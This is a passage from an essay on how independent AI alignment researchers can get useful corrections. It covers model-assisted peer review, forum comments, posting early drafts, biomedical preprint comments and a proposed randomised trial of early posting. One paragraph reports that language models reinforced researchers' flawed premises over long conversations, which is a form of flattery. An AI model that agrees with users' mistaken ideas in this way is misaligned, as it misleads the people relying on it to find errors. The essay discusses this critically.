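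The best experimental evidence concerns models that help human reviewers. For its 2025 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews and had a model look for vague remarks, objections that the paper already answered, and rude language. The model sent suggestions privately to the reviewer before the author saw the review. About 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The same kind of prompt could help a forum commenter whose draft says only that the mathematics "seems off" to name a specific step for the author to check.

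Models might also help when an author and a reviewer can't agree. Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) proposed that both sides try to convince a model acting as arbitrator. They argued that arbitrating is much easier for a model than writing an expert review from scratch. They tested the idea on one paper that ICLR had rejected, so it is still mostly a proposal.

Alignment researchers can already buy more elaborate automated reviews. One service, Refine, charges about $30 to $50 per paper and takes around half an hour. The Alignment Journal's organisers thought highly of Refine's reports, but they knew of no independent, systematic comparison of such services with each other or with human reviewers. They planned to show reviewers an automated report only after the reviewers had submitted their own, so that reviewers wouldn't all focus on the same points.

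The organisers were also developing an automated check for editors to use before review. If it proved reliable, the system might eventually return a paper that had a serious, verifiable problem, with an explanation and an invitation to fix it and resubmit. For an unaffiliated researcher with a false lemma, such an accurate rejection would be more useful than waiting months for an expert.

*The leaky AI safety pipeline*, written by an independent researcher, reports that models reinforced flawed premises. This seems to contradict the AAAI results, but the models were used differently. AAAI gave its model a finished paper and a fixed reviewing task, whereas someone who develops an idea over weeks of conversation gives the model many chances to agree with them. An author who wants errors found would probably do better to start a new conversation, supply only the draft and ask for the weakest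 step. They would still have to verify the answer, which is easier for a numerical counterexample than for an opinion about the project's importance.

### Costs and results compared

The table compares these options with ordinary comments, using the five tests for a useful correction.

| | Forum comment | Volunteer review | Alignment Journal | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the author | Only if a reader decides to write | If the organisers choose the post | If editors send the paper out and find reviewers | Yes, on request |
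| Competent | Varies widely | Depends on the volunteers' fields | Editors look for relevant expertise | Better on details than on importance |
| Specific | From a vague doubt to a counterexample | In depth, by design | Higher pay for excellent reviews | Usually, with some trivial points |
| In time | Minutes to months | After the post appears | Nominally four weeks | Under a day |
| Proves right | Sometimes, in documented cases | Not measured | Too early to tell | Mostly judged by opinion surveys |
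| Cost per review | Readers' unpaid time | Reviewers' unpaid time | About $500–2,000 | From under $1 to about $50 |

The prices in the last row leave out some of the work. At the journal's standard rate, a reviewer would earn $30 an hour for finishing a 20-page paper a week early if the review took 20 hours, about the time Gillen and Harwood needed to find their flaw. An author who gets a cheap automated review also has to spend time checking it. If a $1 report contains ten objections and each takes an hour to check, that is a full day's work, whether or not any objection is right.

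How soon a review must arrive to be useful also depends on what the author does while waiting. Wentworth and Lorell built a second result on their false theorem one day after publishing it. An AI model could have checked the proof overnight, though nobody knows whether it would have found the flaw. A journal reviewer with a four-week deadline would have been too late unless they had held back the second post.

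An author also cannot send the journal a half-finished project and ask whether to continue. To get that advice, the author still has to persuade someone experienced to read a rough draft.

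## Whether posting early drafts improves later research

An unaffiliated researcher who wants advice on a half-finished project can also post it and see who answers. This could improve the finished research in four ways:

- Readers find an error before the author builds more work on it.
- The author notices gaps in the argument while writing it down.
- Readers point out earlier work that the author has missed.
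- A collaborator or funder reads the post and gets in touch.

Authors can notice gaps without posting anything. The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2022) argued that writing tests ideas more strictly than talking does, because a writer has to settle on one sequence of words and can't use tone of voice to carry meaning. He often spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts 50 times. If early posting helps mainly by making people write, an author could gain nearly as much by writing the same draft and keeping it private.

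Some people will only write the draft if they expect to publish it, though. In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn recommended that people without a supervisor hold themselves accountable by deciding at the start to publish a post that answers their research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked.

### Advice from a funder and one researcher's start

Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who studied AI forecasting, applied for a third grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's report on that round of grants, *May 2021* (2021), includes an assessment of her application, which Daniel Eth wrote, according to the EA Forum discussion page *Independent research*. He thought long-term independent researchers risked drifting away from a field's real concerns, getting too little feedback, and producing good work that few people noticed.

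Eth saw no sign that McCaslin was drifting, but he thought her research had received less attention than it deserved. Although she had already shown some unfinished work to senior researchers and heard back from them, he thought she would probably benefit from sharing it more broadly, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had read her work, but he didn't cite a case in which an early post had improved anyone's research. McCaslin wrote about subjects such as the brains of birds and primates, which probably interest more people than a proof about AI systems.

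Steven Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, well before research became his job. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ideas in his free time for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected him and told him exactly what his application lacked. Someone forwarded the application, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later.

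Byrnes's early posts let him discard some poor ideas while he still had a salary. But he didn't say whether readers refuted those ideas or he found the problems himself. The only specific advice he described came from a funder's rejection, and he found it hard to follow in the time he had.

There is better evidence that written work helps researchers get funding. In the same 2021 report, the manager who assessed Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant particularly liked a literature review Shimi wrote. *July 2021*, a later report from the fund by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, includes an assessment of Joe Collman, who was studying how people could use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. The manager thought one of Collman's ideas was promising but couldn't assess it fully because it had no detailed write-up yet. After an interview, Collman got $35,000 and a warning that any renewal would depend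 more on concrete output.

A private document would have solved that problem just as well, but a public post is more useful for reaching people the author doesn't know. One Effective Altruism Forum user reported that they and hiring managers they worked with had invited people to apply, and hired some, after seeing their personal writing. But the fund also gave $2,491 to someone with little record in AI safety whom none of its managers had known well, so a newcomer with a good proposal could sometimes get a small grant without a history of posts.

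### Why rough ideas attract comments

A blogger commenting on *Writing That Provokes Comments* recalled that the posts they considered their worst reliably got more comments. They later learned to start debates with more substantial writing, and found that half-formed ideas supported by facts and references worked better than complete theories. They said complete theories were also more likely to look wrong in retrospect.

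The essay suggests some reasons why a complete theory is harder to criticise than a rough idea. The theory is longer, so a reader has to think about more things at once to decide whether it is bad. If the whole framework seems mistaken, the reader may not know where to begin. It also feels worse to criticise something a person has spent months developing. The essay concludes that a good way to get useful comments is to be slightly wrong and leave readers with an unsolved problem.

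These are two people's impressions, although the essay's author checked the comment counts on their own last few posts. A rough idea also gives readers less to check. If the researcher with the false lemma about small training steps had posted only a plan to add up the divergences, a reader could have mentioned the triangle inequality before there was any proof. But a sketch of the natural latents theorem would not have exposed the flaw in its proof, which came from an approximation that failed under particular conditions.

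Early posts are therefore better suited to questions about direction. Another commenter on the same essay was experimenting with publishing a short post about halfway through an investigation. The post would state tentative conclusions, cite enough sources to show that the research was serious, and ask readers which parts interested them and which they doubted. The commenter would then write up only those parts fully and leave the rest as notes. This could save a lot of polishing, but the commenter wasn't yet sure it worked. An alignment researcher who tried it might also drop the specialised parts of a project because few readers felt able to discuss them.

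### What a weak first version can cost

If only five people can judge a proof and three of them skim a muddled first version, those three may not open the corrected one. Early reactions can also put off later readers. *Writing That Provokes Comments* describes its author's first impulse on seeing a grand theory, which was to skim the comments to find out whether other people thought it was worth reading.

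Posting early drafts is riskiest for newcomers. LessWrong's moderators may reject a rough first post before anyone else sees it, and a few downvotes on a draft can limit how often its author may post. An established researcher can publish a careless sketch and still expect people to read the next version.

Public commitment is another possible drawback of posting early. One alignment researcher argued that comment threads fail to change important beliefs because people don't want to look wrong in public. If that is right, an author who announces a research direction in its first month may defend it for longer than one who told nobody. John Wentworth and David Lorell, by contrast, publicly accepted that their theorem was false soon after seeing the counterexample. But they could check the counterexample by running code, whereas an author whose research direction is merely unpromising can keep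 defending it for years.

Some people also post less because of the replies they expect. One participant in the discussion of what provokes comments found it stressful when lots of people disagreed, and was less likely to write posts that would draw many comments. Private drafts don't always prevent painful disputes. Luke Kemp and a coauthor wrote a paper criticising research on existential risk, and the coauthor said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors through arguments over whether to publish it.

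Authors can also discourage themselves. The commenter Jozdien tried original alignment work early and gained a lot from feedback on their mistakes. But they had expected to contribute something original quickly, and when they didn't, they put off doing more for a long time.

### Quick takes, questions, private drafts and draft events

The usual remedy is to make a post look less like a finished claim. *No, you need to write clearer* originally urged alignment researchers to improve their writing but didn't explain how to share a still-fragile idea. Its author later acknowledged the omission and suggested sharing such ideas on chat servers, in LessWrong's shortform posts (now called quick takes) or with a trusted friend.

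A quick take can be a single paragraph, so it takes little time to read, and the author can drop the idea the next day without retracting an essay. But if the author leaves out the argument, readers will have trouble finding errors in it. Informal places can also become formal as their audiences grow. One commenter described people starting a second blog for writing that wasn't good enough for the first, or a second Twitter account after the first became popular, only for the new one to become popular too.

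A question post doesn't require its author to defend an answer. One LessWrong user imagined an author proposing a way to test an idea, commenters adding other tests, and someone then running the tests and posting the results. Questions are particularly good for finding earlier work because a reader can answer with a link. Authors can also ask them before writing anything that might be wrong.

Sending a draft privately is less likely than posting it to embarrass the author or take up other readers' attention. Hobbhahn advised messaging people first and sending the document only if they agreed. He warned authors not to expect detailed comments from busy people, but thought those without time might suggest someone else. He thought authors who waited too long to ask for feedback could waste time on a plan that someone more senior would have told them would probably fail. But an author has to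 find willing readers, and nobody else can notice what those readers miss.

The Effective Altruism Forum also holds weeks for unfinished work. *Draft Amnesty* (Tremlett, 2026) invited people to publish incomplete or uncertain posts between 23 February and 1 March, using the event as "reputational cover". Writers tag these posts so readers who want only polished work can filter them out. The forum planned a thread for the week before, where people could describe ideas for posts and see whether anyone was interested.

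Drafts still have to make sense. An author can explain that they meant to discuss moral knowledge but got tired of the background reading, which is more useful than a bullet point that only says "insert moral knowledge stuff". Tremlett once used the event to publish an essay that was already polished after months of work, because he would not otherwise have posted it. So for some authors, the event removes a doubt about whether to publish work that may already be finished.

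The amnesty offers limited protection. When a user asked whether it also covered posts that looked like AI-generated filler, Tremlett replied that people would realistically still downvote them, but that he would be less likely to move a poor draft off the main part of the site. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)* advertised the second event of 2025, after one in March, so the organisers evidently thought the format worth repeating. Tremlett considered many of the previous drafts valuable, but gave no evidence on whether their authors went on to do better research.

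### From early posts to a corrected proof

Wentworth's work on abstraction is a good case to trace because its authors, funders and critics left public records. He had written a fair amount on LessWrong and researched some problems about agents before leaving his job. In an early post, *Alignment By Default*, he argued that trained AI models might use the same concepts as people because those concepts are natural features of the world.

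In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop ways of testing this idea, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, said *Alignment By Default* was his favourite of Wentworth's posts and that the new project built on it directly. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, and one scored it lower. The post clearly helped Wentworth get funding. Hubinger also mentioned that two other researchers thought well of Wentworth's work, but he didn't cite any comments under the posts.

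Wentworth and Lorell later worked on natural latents, and some of the changes to that research came from readers.

| Date | Change in the work | Link to a comment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wentworth gets a grant to test his hypothesis | None cited; Hubinger praised the posts themselves |
| September 2025 | None, after Jeremy Gillen voices a suspicion about the proof | Wentworth replied but did not find the flaw |
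| October 2025 | Lorell replaces the false proof, using another measure of error | Strong; he credited Gillen and Alfred Harwood |
| January 2026 | Harwood accepts that one strategy for a larger theorem fails in general | Partial; he and Gillen had already failed to make it work |
| After August 2026 proof | The guaranteed factor falls from 1,771 to 96 | Strong; readers found the improvement |

Readers had the clearest effect on stated theorems and factors. These examples don't show that posting rough drafts works, because the 2025 post presented a finished proof. To benefit fully from Gillen's correction, Wentworth and Lorell would also have had to wait about eight weeks before building on the theorem, and waiting that long after every post would make an author's research very slow.

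### Comments and changes on biomedical preprints

Biomedical researchers have shared early versions of papers on a much larger scale, as preprints, which are manuscripts made public before a journal has finished reviewing them. In *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023) examined 52,736 preprints posted to the two sites in 2020. After an average of seven and a half months, only 7.3% had any comments on either site.

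The researchers classified a sample of the comments, which had a median length of 43 words. After removing replies, comments by the preprints' authors and remarks that weren't about the content, they were left with 1,125. About 62% of these contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, 38% a compliment and 35% a question. About 9% openly questioned one of the paper's conclusions, and about 2% supplied new data or analyses.

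In this sample, about four-fifths of the preprints with comments had at least one comment on their content from an outsider. Combining the figures suggests that only about 4% of all the preprints received an outsider's criticism, correction or suggestion. This estimate is rough, partly because the sample excluded preprints with more than 20 comments.

Journal clubs, university classes and other organised groups wrote about 7% of the comments on content. Their comments had a median length of 426 words, and 74 of the 75 contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. An author who arranges for a reading group to discuss a draft may therefore learn more than one who waits for unsolicited comments.

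Comments can also come too late for an author who keeps working. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* covers 1,983 preprints with exactly one comment each. Comments from outsiders appeared a median of 23 days after the preprint, and full reviews appeared after 46 days. Praise was the most common kind of outside comment, at 42%, while 17% contained criticism and 10% pointed out a specific issue.

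A few preprints attract a lot of attention. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* reports 582 comments on the most discussed preprint, which estimated how many people in a California county had antibodies to the virus, and 54 on the tenth most discussed. As on the forums, most of the discussion was about topics the public already cared about.

Papers change before journals publish them. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion changed substantially in 7.2% of the abstracts unrelated to COVID-19 and 17.2% of those about it. More than half had smaller changes that altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion. In one case the new conclusion contradicted the old one.

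Other estimates vary because researchers counted different things. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* reports substantial differences in 54.6% of 119 trials, often in the results or secondary outcomes, but a changed conclusion in only 1.7%. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* includes observational studies and successive versions of the same preprint, and reports a 24% rate of changes to the abstract's conclusion. *An evaluation of the preprints* from the 2022 mpox outbreak found that at least one aspect of the methods changed in 73% of 60 studies. A longer study period or a new statistical test would count as a change in methods even if the conclusion stayed the same.

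None of these percentages measures the effect of public comments. Journal reviewers had usually read the papers between the two versions, and authors could have found problems themselves or collected more data. Carneiro and colleagues did not check whether authors revised their preprints in response to comments.

The comparison with forum posts is weak for other reasons. A preprint is usually a complete paper by a team whose members have already criticised each other's work, whereas an unaffiliated researcher may post a sketch that nobody else has read. Forum readers are also much more willing to comment. In the small January 2026 sample from LessWrong, 78% of posts had at least one comment. Biomedical researchers mostly agree on what makes a good trial, so a commenter can point to a missing control group, but alignment researchers often disagree about whether a question is worth studying.

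### Why success stories mislead

Byrnes and Wentworth both posted early and went on to do research that other people valued, and many others could tell similar stories. But authors who post early differ from those who don't. They may be more confident, know more people who will reply, or work on subjects that are easier to explain. Any of these could improve their later research even if posting did nothing.

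Comparing researchers who post early drafts with those who don't could be misleading. Suppose 100 experienced researchers and 100 beginners each start a project, and 80 of the experienced researchers but only 20 of the beginners post an early draft. Experienced researchers succeed 60% of the time and beginners 20%, whether or not they post. The success rate would then be 52% among those who post and 28% among those who don't, even though posting has no effect.

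Of the 100 projects with an early draft, 52 succeed, 48 of them by experienced researchers and 4 by beginners. Of the 100 without one, 28 succeed, 12 of them by experienced researchers and 16 by beginners. Early posting appears to nearly double the success rate, although it has no effect.

The bias could also go the other way. If researchers post early mainly when they are stuck, the projects they post will do worse on average, and posting early might look harmful even if it helps. Comparing researchers with the same experience would reduce this bias, but nobody can record everything that affects whether someone posts.

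The stories also come mostly from people who stayed in the field. Someone who posted a rough idea, got two dismissive replies and left is unlikely to write about it on a forum years later. Funders' reports have a similar gap, because they describe the people who got grants.

### A randomised trial of early posting

Chance could decide who posts. Organisers would recruit people starting alignment projects without a supervisor, collect a one-page plan from each, and randomly assign each project to one of four groups:

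| Group | What the author does after six weeks | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Usual work | Continues without writing a draft | The starting point |
| Writing only | Writes a draft and keeps it private | The effect of writing, against usual work |
| Private readers | Writes a draft and sends it to three people | The effect of private feedback, against writing only |
| Public post | Writes a draft and posts it on LessWrong | The effect of posting, against writing only |

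The trial needs a writing-only group because, if public drafts led to better work, researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether the readers or the writing itself had helped. Authors who weren't assigned to post would agree not to do so until the trial ended. Some would talk to friends about their drafts anyway, so the organisers should record all feedback and analyse each project in the group it was assigned to, even if the author broke the rules.

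After six months, every author would submit a finished result, a failed attempt or a short explanation of why they had stopped. The explanations matter because feedback is partly meant to help researchers drop poor directions. If assessors graded only finished papers, they would miss some of the trial's best outcomes.

Three expert assessors would grade each submission without knowing which group it came from. The organisers would first remove names, links, acknowledgements and references to comments. Assessors who had already seen a project's public draft would have to pass that project to someone else. The organisers could also ask assessors to guess each project's group, since guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

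The main outcome should be one overall grade that the organisers define before the trial starts. Assessors could also record serious errors separately from their judgement of whether the author had chosen a sensible direction. The trial could follow the example of Carneiro and colleagues, who registered their protocol in advance, trained their evaluators on sample comments, assigned three evaluators to each preprint and brought in a fourth when all three disagreed. Assessors could use Brierley and colleagues' scale, which runs from a minor alteration of a conclusion to a contradiction, to describe how far each project moved from its plan. But a big change isn't necessarily an improvement, so this measure shouldn't determine the main grade.

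Recruiting enough people would be the hardest part. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of projects needed in each group is about

n = 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the grades (the usual measure of how widely they vary). If posting improves grades by half a standard deviation, each group needs 64 projects, or 256 in all. That is already a lot for a field whose main forum had between 50 and 100 members in 2021.

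The average effect could easily be smaller, because many drafts won't get a useful reply. Suppose one public draft in five gets a correction that improves the final grade by a full standard deviation, and the others gain nothing. The average improvement is only 0.2 standard deviations, and a trial needs 400 projects per group to detect it. A trial with 64 per group would probably find no clear difference, even though posting had greatly helped a fifth of the people who did it.

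A cheaper pilot could begin with 50 volunteers who all post drafts. Assessors would count how many received a specific, correct comment within a month and how many authors acted on it. If only two or three authors did, organisers would know they needed either a much larger trial or a way to guarantee each draft a reader.
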